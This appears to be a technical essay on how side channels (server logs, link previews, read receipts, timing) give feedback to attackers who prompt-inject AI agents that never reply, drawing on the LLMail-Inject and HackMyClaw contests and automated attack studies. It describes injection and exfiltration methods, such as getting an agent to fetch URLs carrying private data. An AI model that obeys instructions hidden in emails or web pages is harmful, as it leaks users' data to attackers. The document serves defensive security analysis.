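# Side channels that give attackers feedback from AI agents that never reply

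## Agents that read messages but do not answer the sender

An AI agent is a language model that can take actions through tools, such as searching the web, editing a file or sending an email. People give agents a lot of material written by strangers, such as emails to sort, web pages to summarise and invoices to extract figures from. These agents are often silent, meaning that they process a stranger's content but do not reply to that stranger.

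These agents attract attackers because text that an agent reads can change what it does. An attacker who hides instructions in an email to a silent agent gets no reply, so they can't directly tell whether the agent followed them. They may still find out indirectly, for example from a visit logged by their web server, a read receipt or a change to a public file. Such a signal is called a side channel, a term from computer security for an unintended, observable signal that reveals something about what a system did internally. The entry for *side channel* in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, covers attackers who infer a secret from a program's running time, memory use or power consumption. With a silent agent, the secret is often only whether the last message worked.

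### How a message can steer an agent

An agent works in a loop. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) represents the model's context at step $t$ as $H_t = (T_u, A_{1:t-1}, O_{1:t-1})$, where $T_u$ is the user's task, $A_{1:t-1}$ is the actions so far, and $O_{1:t-1}$ is their results. The model uses this context to produce its next action, which may include tool calls. A tool call consists of the name of an outside function and the arguments to pass to it, for instance an email tool with a recipient and a body. The surrounding software runs the calls and adds the results to the context. The loop repeats until the model produces an output with no tool call.

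The weakness is in the last term, $O$. When a user asks for a summary of today's unread mail, the text of every message enters the same context as the user's request. The model receives trusted and untrusted text as a single sequence, and Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that models cannot reliably judge the importance of instructions by their source.

In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) gave the name indirect prompt injection to attacks that hide instructions in content an agent reads, to make it act for the attacker instead of its user. In a direct injection the attacker types to the model, whereas an indirect injection reaches the agent through an outside source it consults while doing a user's legitimate task. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) stresses that the attacker need not interact with the agent at the moment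 it acts. Email suits an attacker better than a web page, because anyone who knows the address can send the agent a message, while instructions on a web page have no effect until an agent retrieves the page.

Models have become harder to trick into passing on private information. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that most known attempts to do this with ChatGPT fail because the model refuses. The most effective attempts now resemble the social engineering that fraudsters use on people. OpenAI still designs its products on the assumption that some attempts will succeed.

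### Silent toward the sender, not toward the world

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest, run in two phases between December 2024 and April 2025, to attack an email assistant that was not asked to reply to senders. A simulated user asked the assistant to summarise recent messages, one of which came from a contestant. The summary went to the user, and the contestant never saw it. But the assistant also had a tool that could send email to anyone, and the contestant tried to make it use that tool without the user's authority.

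An attacker can use an agent to steal data if the agent has what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. An inbox assistant needs the first two to do its job. It can have the third even if it never replies to messages, because Willison counts any tool that can make a web request, including one that loads an image or offers the user a link to click.

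In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to summarise a web page whose metadata contained hidden instructions, and recorded the network traffic leaving the agent's environment. In 480 runs, the agent sent sensitive context to the researchers' server with a probability of about 0.89. Checks on the final answer missed 95% of the successful attacks. The researchers used a small model, qwen2.5:7b, put the sensitive data directly in its context and did not clean the page's text, so the 0.89 is a poor guide to a well-defended product. The missed detections matter more, because an agent's answer and its traffic are separate outputs, and an owner cannot tell from a good summary what else the agent sent.

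### The stages of one attempt

Before an outsider can see any effect, the message must arrive, enter the model's context, and pass any filter. The model must then act on it in a way that leaves a trace visible from outside.

Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, sorted the 461,640 contest submissions by how far they got along a similar chain. A defence caught 49.66% of them after retrieval. Another 46.80% got past the defence but produced no tool call. In about 1%, the assistant called the tool with the wrong content or destination, and 0.72% achieved everything the contestant wanted. The contest's original models, Phi-3 and GPT-4o-mini, are old, so the exact percentages matter less than the overall pattern. An attacker who could see only complete successes would get no feedback on more than 99% of such submissions, and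 could not tell whether a filter had caught the message or the model had ignored it. The contestants did not have this problem because the organisers told them, after each submission, which objectives they had met. A real silent agent gives no such report, but a side channel can supply part of one, and how much depends on the stage it exposes.

A bounced message shows that the address is wrong or the mail system refused it. The absence of a bounce shows very little, and neither outcome reveals anything about the model.

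*Reading.* Evidence that the text entered the model's context lets an attacker distinguish a message the agent ignored from one it never received. This matters because an agent may read only part of an inbox. In the contest's harder levels, a search selected the ten emails most relevant to the user's question, and the contestant's email had to be among them to reach the model.

A signal from the filtering stage gives the attacker information about the defence, but filters act at different points. Some examine only the text, while TaskTracker, one of the contest's defences, compares the model's internal activity before and after it processes the email. The organisers recorded tool calls whether or not a defence had flagged the message, and Abdelnabi and colleagues found that detected attacks triggered the tool at substantially higher rates than undetected ones. Hashmi and colleagues report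 that roughly 10% of all submissions led to a tool call, but only about 1.7% did so undetected. A filter that raised an alarm but let the agent continue would therefore have flagged most of those calls without preventing them or any outward sign of them.

If an agent makes a tool call with the wrong arguments, the attack fails, but an attacker who can see the call learns that the model at least partly followed their instructions.

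A signal from an outside effect implies that the attempt succeeded at every earlier step. If no signal appears, the attempt may have failed at any step, or the agent may have done something no outsider can see, such as labelling a message in the user's own mailbox.

Security evaluations tend to assume one of two extremes. He and colleagues define a "realistic" attacker, who cannot observe the agent's inputs or outputs, and an "adaptive" attacker, who sees both and adjusts later attempts based on earlier results. They consider the adaptive attacker unlikely in practice and include it as a stress test. An attacker with a side channel falls somewhere between the two.

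### Feedback, exfiltration and covert channels

Feedback is anything the attacker observes after one attempt that helps them choose the next. It need not contain private data; a visit to a web server is enough. Exfiltration means moving private data to a place the attacker can read. OpenSSF's *Exfiltration* (2025), a glossary entry from a foundation for open-source security, uses NIST's wording, "unauthorized transfer of information from a system".

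A covert channel is used for deliberate signalling. NIST's definition requires "two cooperating entities" that pass information by an unintended or unauthorised route, in breach of the system's security policy. A side channel needs no cooperation. An agent that happens to take longer over suspicious messages creates a side channel if the sender can see the delay, whereas two programs that had agreed to signal through delays would be using a covert channel. Prompt injection makes the distinction somewhat less clear, because a hijacked agent may send a signal on the attacker's behalf although nobody on the user's side agreed to it.

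A single web request can give an attacker both private data and feedback. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a site receives the full address a visitor requests, and that sites commonly log these addresses. If an attacker induces an agent to request an address containing private data, the attacker can read the data in the log, even when the chat shows nothing unusual. The attacker also learns from the request that the agent got as far as making it.

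A defence can make an agent less likely to leak secrets but still let an attacker detect its activity. OpenAI lets its agents load an address automatically only if an independent crawler has already found that exact address on the public web, which makes the address unlikely to contain one user's secrets. An attacker who owns a public page may still see the agent's visit in the page's log.

### Confinement and blind database attacks

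*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes the underlying problem. A customer runs someone else's program on confidential data and wants to be sure that the program passes nothing to its owner. Even if the program cannot access the owner's files, it can encode information in the amount of the bill, which the owner must see. It can also signal to another program by opening and closing files in a pattern, or by varying its load on the machine, which changes how fast the other program runs. The load channel is noisy, but Lampson pointed out that suitable coding can get information through reliably as long as the load has any effect on the other program's speed.

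Lampson divided these leaks into storage, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels "not intended for information transfer at all", a narrower use of "covert" than NIST's. Forbidding the program to call any other program would confine it, but Lampson judged this rule quite impractical. He instead proposed masking, in which the customer determines what goes into each legitimate or covert channel and the operating system enforces this, slowing the program down if necessary. Because enforcement may take substantial resources, Lampson also allowed for accepting some leakage and limiting its amount. Restricting the form of the bill, for example, could reduce that leak to a few bits or tens of bits. The silent agent differs from Lampson's program in that the adversary did not write it and contributes only a message.

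Database attackers later faced a problem closer to that of attacking an agent that never replies. In SQL injection, after which Willison named prompt injection, an attacker inserts database commands into a web application's input. *Data-mining with SQL Injection and Inference* (Litchfield, 2005) distinguished attacks that return data over the same connection, attacks that use another route such as the database's own email function, and inference attacks. In an inference attack, no data is transferred, and the attacker deduces a value from a difference in how the application behaves. *(more) Advanced SQL Injection* (Anley, 2002) had already introduced time delays as a way to get information out of a database.

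These techniques became known as blind SQL injection. According to OWASP's *Blind SQL Injection*, a reference page from a web security foundation, the attacker asks the database a series of true-or-false questions and infers each answer from a change in the page or a delay in the response. Hiding the output made the attack slower and harder but didn't prevent it. A single observation of an agent is weaker evidence than one of a database, because a language model may respond differently to the same message, while a database normally gives the same answer to the same query.

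### Enforced and requested silence

An owner can enforce an agent's silence by giving it no tool for sending mail or by blocking its network traffic. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) argues for enforcement: "An agent that cannot send email cannot be hijacked into sending email." An owner can also leave the agent able to send mail and instruct it in the prompt not to, relying on the model to comply.

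Instructions in the prompt can work well. HackMyClaw, a public challenge to extract a secret from an agent by email, used fifteen lines of prompt to forbid disclosure, and Irarrázaval (2026), in *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News*, reports no leak in 4,000 attempts. Still, instructions only work if the agent follows them, and prompt injection tries to change what the agent does. Withholding a permission doesn't depend on the agent's compliance. In experiments by Lan and colleagues, defences in the prompt offered limited protection, while network controls, such as a list of permitted sites, did considerably better. OpenAI compares the agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The worker has rules to follow, but the company's software also caps refunds because the company expects some customers to mislead the worker.

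Enforcement covers only the routes the owner thought of. An agent with no email tool may still open web pages. Some requests come from other software. *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* (Willison, 2024) describes how Slack and Discord fetch any address that appears in a chat to show a title and a preview image. If the agent writes an address into the chat, the chat service visits it, whatever the agent's permissions are.

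### Signals and the stages they reveal

The signals differ in who can see them and in how precisely they locate an attempt along the chain.

| Signal | What an outsider observes | Who can observe it | Stage it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery error | A notice that the message did not arrive | The sender | Delivery |
| Read receipt | A notice that a person or program opened the message | The sender | Reading, though not necessarily by the model |
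| Link or image fetch | A request in a web server's log | Whoever runs the server | Action, if the agent made the request; possibly only display, if mail software did |
| Link preview | A request from a chat service | Whoever runs the server | Action, if the agent posted the address |
| Tool call with an outside effect | A new email, a calendar invitation or an edit to a shared file | Anyone who receives or can open the changed item | Action and outside effect |
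| Timing | The delay before some visible event | Anyone who can see that event | Filtering or action, often without telling them apart |
| Counts and errors | A change in a visible total, or a failure notice | Anyone with access to the total or the notice | Filtering or action, depending on the source |
| Changed treatment of later messages | A later message gets a different result | The sender of the later message | Filtering, or a lasting change in the agent's memory |

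## How much a weak signal can tell an attacker

An attacker can learn much more from one yes-or-no signal than from another. Mutual information, a measure from information theory, gives the amount learned from each in bits.

### Measuring a signal in bits

Suppose the owner of an agent may or may not have switched on a certain filter, and an attacker considers the two equally likely. The attacker's uncertainty is one bit, the same as for the toss of a fair coin. Mutual information is the average amount by which seeing a signal reduces uncertainty about a hidden fact:

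$$I(Z;T) = H(T) - H(T \mid Z)$$

Here $T$ is the hidden fact, $Z$ is the signal, $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about $T$ before seeing the signal, and $H(T \mid Z)$ is the average uncertainty that remains afterward. For a silent agent, the useful measure is bits per message, the average information the attacker gains from one attempt.

If the attacker's web server receives a visit whenever the filter is off and never when it is on, the visit log carries one full bit about the filter. A read receipt that arrives in either case carries zero bits about the filter, although it may reveal other things. Most signals fall in between. A signal that is right 90% of the time carries about 0.53 bit, and one that is right 60% of the time carries about 0.03.

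An attacker with 0.1 bit of information about a yes-or-no question about the filter will still guess the answer wrong at least 32% of the time, compared with 50% for a blind guess. This follows from an inequality in Scarlett and Cevher (2019), *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*.

Weak signals can add up, however. *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (Liu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) describes an earlier experiment on visits to 100 websites through Tor, a network that conceals who is communicating with whom. More than half of the traffic features, such as packet counts, each carried less than one bit of information about which site was visited. All the features together carried about 6.6 bits, almost all of the 6.64 needed to identify one site in 100.

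### Kaneko and Baldwin's formula and experiments

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, used mutual information to estimate how many queries an attack on a language model needs. In their setup, $T$ is what the attacker wants to find out, such as the text of a hidden prompt or whether a request will get past the model's safeguards. $Z$ is everything the model reveals in response to one query. If the attacker accepts a probability $\varepsilon$ of failure, they claim that any strategy needs at least

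$$N \ge \frac{\log_2(1/\varepsilon)}{I}$$

queries, where $I$ is the most information that one query can reveal. The claim covers adaptive attackers too.

The researchers tested the formula on seven models: GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1, three sizes of OLMo 2 and two versions of Llama 4. The attacker tried to extract the developer's hidden instructions (system-prompt leakage), get the model to produce harmful output (jailbreaking), or recover an article that the researchers had made the model forget (relearning). The attacker always saw the model's answer, and in some conditions also saw the logits (the model's numerical scores for possible next words), the model's written reasoning, or both.

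An attack took about a thousand queries when the attacker saw only the answer, about a hundred with logits, and a few dozen with the full reasoning. Kaneko and Baldwin estimate that the additional outputs leaked only about half a bit more per query.

They then plotted the number of queries against the information per query, both on logarithmic scales, and fitted a line for each model. A slope of −1 means doubling the information per query halves the number of queries. For adaptive attacks, the slopes ranged from −0.97 to −1.03. For non-adaptive attacks, which paraphrased a starting prompt until a version worked, they ranged from −0.32 to 0.26, so more information per query made little consistent difference to the number of queries.

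The contrast partly results from the design, since the paraphrasing attack did not use the logits even when they were available. The adaptive attacks also searched differently, so their advantage may not come from feedback alone. The drop within the adaptive attacks as the model disclosed more is better evidence that feedback helps an attacker.

Kaneko and Baldwin estimated the information $I$ by training neural networks to calculate a lower bound on it and taking the highest of three results. If the true $I$ is higher, an attacker needs fewer queries than the formula suggests, and a defender who relies on the formula would underestimate the risk. The paper is inconsistent about GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Its setup lists these two models for jailbreaking only, but the published slopes are supposed to be averages over all three tasks.

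### Where the formula fails

The formula fails in the simplest case. In the filter example, if the signal is always right, one message answers the question with no chance of error. But for $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $I = 1$, the formula gives a minimum of ten messages, because $\log_2 1000$ is about 9.97.

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Attacking Masked Cryptographic Implementations*, a study of side channels in hardware, state the general rule that no adversary can extract more information than the secret contains. A yes-or-no fact contains at most one bit, so an attacker cannot learn ten bits from it, however certain they want to be. *Spore* (2026), which reuses the formula unchanged to analyse privacy attacks, also includes the one-bit limit for a yes-or-no target.

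The mistake is near the end of the proof. It starts from Fano's inequality, a standard result that links the error rate of a guess to the information behind it:

$$N I \ge H(T) - H_T(P_{\text{err}})$$

The last term is the uncertainty that can remain when the attacker guesses wrong with probability $P_{\text{err}}$. Kaneko and Baldwin argue that this remainder is less than $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$, and conclude that $N I$ must be at least $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$. But the inequality subtracts the remainder, so an upper bound on it shows only that $N I$ is at least $H(T) - \log_2(1/\varepsilon)$, a much weaker statement. Kaneko and Baldwin kept the same theorem and proof in the version published at the NeurIPS conference.

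Even when the signal is noisy, an attacker can need fewer observations than the formula's minimum. Suppose a signal is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent. An attacker who takes the majority result of nine observations will be wrong about 0.09% of the time. The formula gives a minimum of 19 observations for an error rate of 0.1%.

Repeated observations reduce the error from a noisy signal. In this example, the error falls from 10% with one observation to 2.8% with three and 0.9% with five, so each extra pair of observations cuts it by about two-thirds. An agent that responds inconsistently to the same message therefore slows an attacker down, but the attacker can compensate by repeating the message a moderate number of times.

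The measured slopes do not settle the matter either way. They test whether the number of queries is inversely proportional to $I$, and the correct bounds have $I$ in the same place. The error is in the numerator. For a fact with two equally likely answers, Scarlett and Cevher's inequality leads to

$$N \ge \frac{1 - H_2(\varepsilon)}{I}$$

where $H_2(\varepsilon)$ is the uncertainty, in bits, of an event with probability $\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the numerator is 0.53, whereas Kaneko and Baldwin's is 3.3.

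### A bound that holds for larger secrets

Many secrets have more than two possible values. Suppose one has $K$ equally likely values, and the attacker wants to identify the right one with an error rate of at most $\varepsilon$. The attacker starts with $\log_2 K$ bits of uncertainty.

Some uncertainty may remain at the end. Whether the guess is right accounts for at most one bit of it. If the guess is wrong, which happens at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the time, the truth could be any of the other possibilities, and this adds at most $\varepsilon \log_2 K$ bits on average. The messages must have supplied the rest:

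$$N \ge \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\log_2 K - 1}{I}$$

Kaneko and Baldwin also derive this form, assuming that the observations are independent once the hidden fact is fixed. It is sound for large $K$, but it gives no useful limit when there are only two possibilities, because the numerator is then negative.

Scarlett and Cevher extend the argument to adaptive attackers. For this extension, $I$ must be an upper bound on what any message can reveal, whatever the attacker has already learned. Their version also assumes that earlier messages affect a response only through the attacker's choice of the next message. An agent that remembers earlier messages may not satisfy this assumption.

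A defender can use the bound to estimate how many messages an attacker would need to learn a secret. For $K = 2^{20}$, slightly more than the number of six-digit codes, and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the numerator is $0.9 \times 20 - 1 = 17$, so the attacker needs at least $17/I$ messages. That is 17 messages at one bit each, or 1,700 at 0.01 bit. The bound is slightly too low. With perfect yes-or-no answers, the true minimum is 20, because 19 answers can distinguish only half of the possibilities.

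Only information about the secret counts towards $I$. Cheng and colleagues simulated devices that protect a key by mixing it with random numbers. As measurements accumulated, information about the devices' internal values kept growing, but information about each byte of the key could never exceed eight bits. Similarly, a web server's log entry may contain a time, a network address and the name of the visiting software, yet reveal almost nothing about an agent's filter.

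### Why rare signals carry little

A signal's unpredictability limits how much information it can carry. If a signal appears once in 1,000 messages, the attacker can nearly always predict its absence, so it carries at most about 0.011 bit per message. The table applies this limit to the 20-bit secret.

| How often the signal appears | Most bits per message | Fewest messages to identify the secret with 90% reliability |
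|---|---|---|
| Half the time | 1 | 17 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.469 | 37 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.0808 | 211 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0114 | 1,491 |

An attacker learns little from a signal that appears only on success when nearly every attempt fails. In the LLMail-Inject contest, 0.72% of submissions succeeded completely and roughly 10% triggered a tool call. At these rates, an attacker who could see only complete successes would gain at most 0.06 bit per submission, while one who could see every tool call might gain up to 0.47 bit, nearly eight times as much. A defender therefore has reason to hide signs of partial progress, even if complete successes remain visible.

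The average combines two very different outcomes. If a signal appears once in 1,000 messages, each silence gives the attacker about 0.0014 bit of information, and each appearance gives about ten bits. The appearance is valuable because it shows the attacker that this particular message worked. The average is low because the attacker usually gets many silences first. If the attacker's success rate rises, the signal becomes less rare and each message can reveal more on average.

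### Learning a fact and finding a message that works

All these bounds apply to learning a hidden fact, but an attacker usually wants a message that makes the agent act. An attacker may know for certain that a filter is on and still have no message that passes it, so the number of messages needed to learn that fact may greatly understate the work of an attack.

Kaneko and Baldwin's figures are also hard to transfer to silent agents. Their attackers saw the model's direct answer in every condition, and even the least informative condition gave them whole sentences. An outsider watching a silent agent may have only a line in a server log. The experiments also didn't measure side channels such as delays. MBZUAI's *How many queries does it take to break an AI?* (2025), an article from the researchers' university, acknowledges that delays and caching can leak information that the estimates miss.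 The experiments support the claim that adaptive attacks need fewer queries when attackers get more feedback, but they don't establish a thousand queries as a safe limit for an agent's inbox.

Attackers can also succeed while learning nothing. As $I$ approaches zero, the bounds on learning a fact rise without limit, yet someone who simply keeps sending messages may eventually get one through. If each attempt has an independent probability $p$ of working, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

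$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, an attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts, and about a 95% chance in 3,000. An attacker who wants to cause damage, such as deleting the user's files, needs no feedback for this. One who wants to steal data only needs to see the data arrive. Hiding side channels doesn't change the chance that each attempt succeeds, but limiting how many messages a sender can submit reduces the number of attempts.

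The calculation makes the strong assumption that attempts are independent. If a filter blocks a message every time, sending it 1,000 times achieves nothing. The calculation is more accurate when the outcome depends on randomness in the model's output, or when the attacker's messages differ enough to fail for different reasons.

The same arithmetic helps interpret a clean record, such as HackMyClaw's 4,000 attempts without a leak. If every attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of causing a leak, all 4,000 would fail only about 2% of the time, so the typical chance was probably lower. At 0.01% per attempt, all 4,000 would fail about two-thirds of the time, but an agent that handled 10,000 such messages would still have a 63% chance of leaking at least once.

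## Experiments with and without feedback

Two public contests have tested email agents that don't reply to their attackers. In Microsoft's LLMail-Inject, the organisers told contestants how far each attempt had got. In HackMyClaw, which began in February 2026, contestants learned almost nothing from a failed attempt. Researchers have also built automated attackers, some of which get a full record of the agent's actions while others get nothing.

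### LLMail-Inject: feedback after every attempt

In total, 839 people made 461,640 attempts with 208,095 different prompts. Abdelnabi and colleagues divided the first phase into 40 challenges, each combining one of four inbox set-ups, one of two models and one of five defences. In the simplest set-up, the assistant summarised two emails, one of them from the contestant. In the most complex, a search of the inbox had to retrieve the contestant's email, which then had to make the assistant take a profit forecast from another email and send it to an outside address.

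Contestants never saw the assistant's output, but the contest website showed them five results for each submission: whether the email had reached the model, whether it had evaded the defence, whether the assistant had called its email tool, and whether the call had the right recipient and content. They also knew which defence they faced and roughly how it worked. The organisers withheld the assistant's standing instructions and the exact name of its email tool.

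Based on the first-phase counts, the five results together could carry up to about 1.7 bits per submission, far more than reports of complete successes alone. Failed attempts also carried no penalty, so contestants could send a message just to see how a defence reacted. Abdelnabi and colleagues think some may have done so, and a language model that labelled the data classed 9,452 first-phase prompts as containing no injection. Contestants could also resend a failed message in case it had failed by chance.

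The first phase drew 370,724 submissions. The contestant's email reached the model in about 362,000 of them, and the defences flagged roughly half of these.

| First-phase outcome | Defence raised no alarm | Defence raised an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| All submissions | 180,000 | 183,000 |
| Assistant called the email tool | 7,200 | 34,000 |
| Call had the right recipient | 6,100 | 28,600 |
| Call also had the right content | 3,000 | 21,400 |

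A submission counted as a success only if it made the assistant do exactly what the contestant wanted without triggering a defence, and 3,000 did. Another 21,400 got the assistant to do what the contestant wanted but triggered a defence, so the defences caught about 88% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

The assistant called the tool in about 19% of the flagged submissions and 4% of the others. Abdelnabi and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off for attackers between escaping detection and steering the model. But the two groups aren't fully comparable, because some challenges had no detector and relied on spotlighting, a defence that marks emails as data so that the model won't treat them as instructions. Submissions to those challenges could never be flagged, and almost none succeeded when the model was Phi-3 and the inbox held many emails.

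The trade-off makes the contest's feedback especially useful, because a message that the model ignores and one that a filter catches need different corrections.

### What the defences cost the attackers

Teams put very different amounts of effort into different challenges, so Abdelnabi and colleagues compared the defences by the share of teams that eventually beat each one. In the profit-forecast set-up with GPT-4o-mini, 60% of the teams that tried beat a text classifier, a Microsoft product that examines only the wording of the email. The share was 53% for spotlighting and 44% for TaskTracker, which monitors the model's internal activity. The best single defence, which 32% of teams beat, was an LLM judge, a second language model instructed to look for injections. When all the defences ran together, 17% of teams beat them.

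The judge also took more attempts to beat. Teams that beat it made 506 attempts on average before their first success, compared with 159 for TaskTracker and 89 for the text classifier.

The number of attempts varied widely between teams. For the judge, the standard deviation was 948 attempts, nearly twice the average of 506, so some teams needed far more than the average and many needed far fewer. The averages also exclude teams that never succeeded. More teams failed against the judge, so its real advantage is probably larger than the averages indicate. Teams got feedback on every attempt, so the contest didn't measure how many they would have needed without it.

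For the second phase, the organisers strengthened most of the defences at once and blocked rewordings of attacks that had already worked. Contestants made another 90,916 submissions, but none succeeded against GPT-4o-mini with all the defences combined, even though contestants received the same feedback as before.

Some evidence suggests that contestants adapted to the stronger defences. The original text classifier caught 60% of the first-phase attacks that had triggered the tool, but only 43% of those from the second phase. The original version of TaskTracker, however, caught 76% of the earlier attacks and 90% of the later ones. The organisers changed so much between phases that they can't say which change reduced the success rate most.

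Abdelnabi and colleagues ran the combined defences on 1,000 real business emails from the archive of the energy company Enron. The defences wrongly flagged 10% of the emails, so they would be awkward to use in their current form.

### HackMyClaw: almost no feedback

*Get Your Claws On The Secrets* (2026), the home page of the HackMyClaw contest, invited anyone to email an AI assistant called Fiu and trick it into revealing a file of credentials. Fernando Irarrázaval built Fiu with OpenClaw, software for running a personal AI assistant, and Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model. The prize rose from $100 to $1,000. Fiu could send email, but its instructions required its owner's approval first. Only a successful attacker would get a reply, which would contain the credentials.

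*What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* reports that Fiu received 4,000 emails from 1,600 senders in the first three days. Willison (2026) reports in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* that the total later reached about 6,000 attempts. Nobody obtained the credentials.

Attackers did get some feedback. A public log listed senders and times, so people could check that their emails had arrived. The agent also sent one batch of replies. In *HackMyClaw* (hentrep, 2026), a thread on the technology forum Hacker News, a contestant announced that either they had got the agent to answer or Irarrázaval had written the reply by hand. Irarrázaval explained that the agent had followed an order to send a snarky reply to the last 50 attackers. A signal can mislead an attacker if the owner can also produce it. Without the explanation, this contestant might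 have kept developing a message that had achieved nothing.

The log may have revealed more than arrival times. Another commenter in hentrep's thread said it showed how the agent had classified each email. According to the commenter, the agent had grown more suspicious over a few hours, and messages it might once have labeled a "friendly hello" were coming up as "unknown" or "social engineering". While those labels were visible, contestants could see how the agent judged their messages, and a label with several possible values can carry more information than a yes or no. The contest page mentions only senders and times, so it is unclear how long the labels were public.

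### Why HackMyClaw is weak evidence about silence

The contest is good evidence that most casual attacks on this particular agent would fail, but much weaker evidence that the agent's silence protected it, because several other factors also helped.

One was the model. Irarrázaval thinks its strength is probably why nobody succeeded, and would like to repeat the test with weaker models. In hentrep's thread, a commenter who runs OpenClaw on a different model, Kimi K2.5, said it was terrible at resisting injections and also gave away secrets unprompted, because it mixed up the people it was talking to. This is only one person's experience, but it suggests the same software can behave very differently with another model.

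The agent also read its email in batches, every hour at first and every three hours later. Since 4,000 emails in three days is about 55 an hour, a typical batch would have held dozens of attacks. The commenter jimrandomh argued that the clumsy attacks in a batch would make the subtle ones easier to spot. Irarrázaval agreed that this affected the exercise, and said that using a new assistant for each email would be a better test but would cost more.

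After a few hundred attacks, the agent also started skipping emails that looked like injections, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. Around the 500th email, it wrote in its memory that the volume suggested "a coordinated security exercise". Some people had emailed to congratulate it on its popularity on Hacker News. An attacker who sends one careful message to an ordinary inbox would face an agent with less warning.

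These problems also weaken the conclusions that can be drawn from the results. If all 6,000 attempts had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be below about 0.05%, with 95% confidence. But the attempts were not independent or alike. One person sent 20 variations in four minutes, and if one was bound to fail, the others probably were too. Treating each of the 2,000 people as a single attempt raises the limit to 0.15%. Using only the 500 or so emails that arrived before the agent recognised the contest raises it to about 0.6%.

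Even the highest of these limits applies only to attackers like those who took part. Someone with a more sophisticated approach might succeed where 6,000 attempts failed. Willison was surprised by the result and thinks AI companies' training against injection is working, but he still advises against using an agent anywhere a successful attack could do irreversible damage.

Several critics objected to the agent's silence. One asked how they could know whether it had leaked a secret. Another compared the contest to attacking a web service that returns no response, and asked for a simulator in which a persistent attacker could learn from each attempt. Irarrázaval replied that the silence was realistic, because most OpenClaw assistants would need a person's approval before answering anyone.

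Irarrázaval nevertheless thinks replies would have made the agent easier to attack. With unlimited funds, Irarrázaval would have had the agent answer every email, because "Each reply is information." Attackers could have tested its limits and built rapport over several exchanges. In Irarrázaval's view, a patient attacker who exchanges 20 emails with an agent is more dangerous than one who sends 20 variations at once.

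That argument combines two effects of a reply. A reply gives the attacker information, and it continues a conversation, which may itself make the agent more cooperative. A side channel such as a logged web request provides only the information, so it may be less useful to an attacker than a reply, even if Irarrázaval is right about replies.

### The two contests side by side

LLMail-Inject gave attackers detailed feedback, and about 3,000 first-phase submissions succeeded. HackMyClaw gave them very little, and no attack succeeded. Feedback may partly explain the difference, but the contests also used different models, defences and goals.

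LLMail-Inject participants were also far more persistent, making an average of 550 attempts each, while HackMyClaw's made about three. The teams that beat the LLM judge had needed 506 attempts on average. Feedback may be one reason that LLMail-Inject participants kept going, since seeing a message get one stage further encourages another try. They also had a leaderboard, a larger prize fund and no penalty for failure, whereas HackMyClaw asked people in its rules to be reasonable about repeated attempts and threatened to ban automated mass mailing. HackMyClaw therefore mostly tested messages that nobody had refined against their target.

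### Automated attackers

Automated studies avoid some of these problems because a program makes all the attempts, and researchers can control what it sees.

*AGENTVIGIL* (Wang, Siu and colleagues, 2025) let its attacker see only whether each attack had succeeded. An attacker could plausibly get this feedback from some agents that never reply. For example, an attacker who tries to make an agent email them can check their inbox. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated personal-assistant tasks, the system succeeded on 71% of a set of tasks against o3-mini, compared with 38% for the benchmark's handcrafted attacks. On a benchmark of web-browsing tasks, it reached 70% against GPT-4o, compared with 36%.

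Feedback accounts for less than half of each improvement. The initial attack prompts achieved 63% and 54% before the system had adapted anything, and ten rounds of testing and selection added 8 and 16 percentage points.

*IterInject* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave the attacker a record of the agent's visible actions, including its tool calls and their results. The attacker could use this record to tell whether the agent had ignored an attack, detected it, partly followed it or carried it out. On AgentDojo, success rates against four models were 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with the benchmark's standard attacks.

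The researchers also ran AgentVigil on the same tasks. IterInject did better by 3 to 9 points on three models and slightly worse on the fourth. On InjectAgent, another benchmark, it was 11 and 15 points ahead on two models and roughly level on the others. This fits the idea that more detailed feedback helps, but the two systems also differ in how they write and choose new attacks, so the detail may not be the reason IterInject did better on most models.

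With defences switched on, the extra information mattered less. Chen and colleagues tested four of AgentDojo's defences with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The most effective one, which isolates the agent's tool calls from untrusted content, held every type of attack to a 0.4% success rate. Against the other three, the success rates of IterInject and AgentVigil were within about one percentage point of each other.

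Chen and colleagues also removed parts of their system to see how much each contributed. In attacks meant to cause direct harm to users of Qwen3.5-27B, a ready-made disguise alone succeeded 24% of the time, and a disguise with repeated refinement succeeded 67%. But refinement gave the attacker both feedback and more attempts, and either could explain the increase.

Another of their comparisons comes closer to isolating the effect of feedback. When the attacker could also consult the complete history of its earlier attempts and their results, the success rate for data theft rose from 34% to 60%. The average number of refinements per target hardly changed, from 2.45 to 2.69. Knowing which steps worked before seems to help in an attack with several steps.

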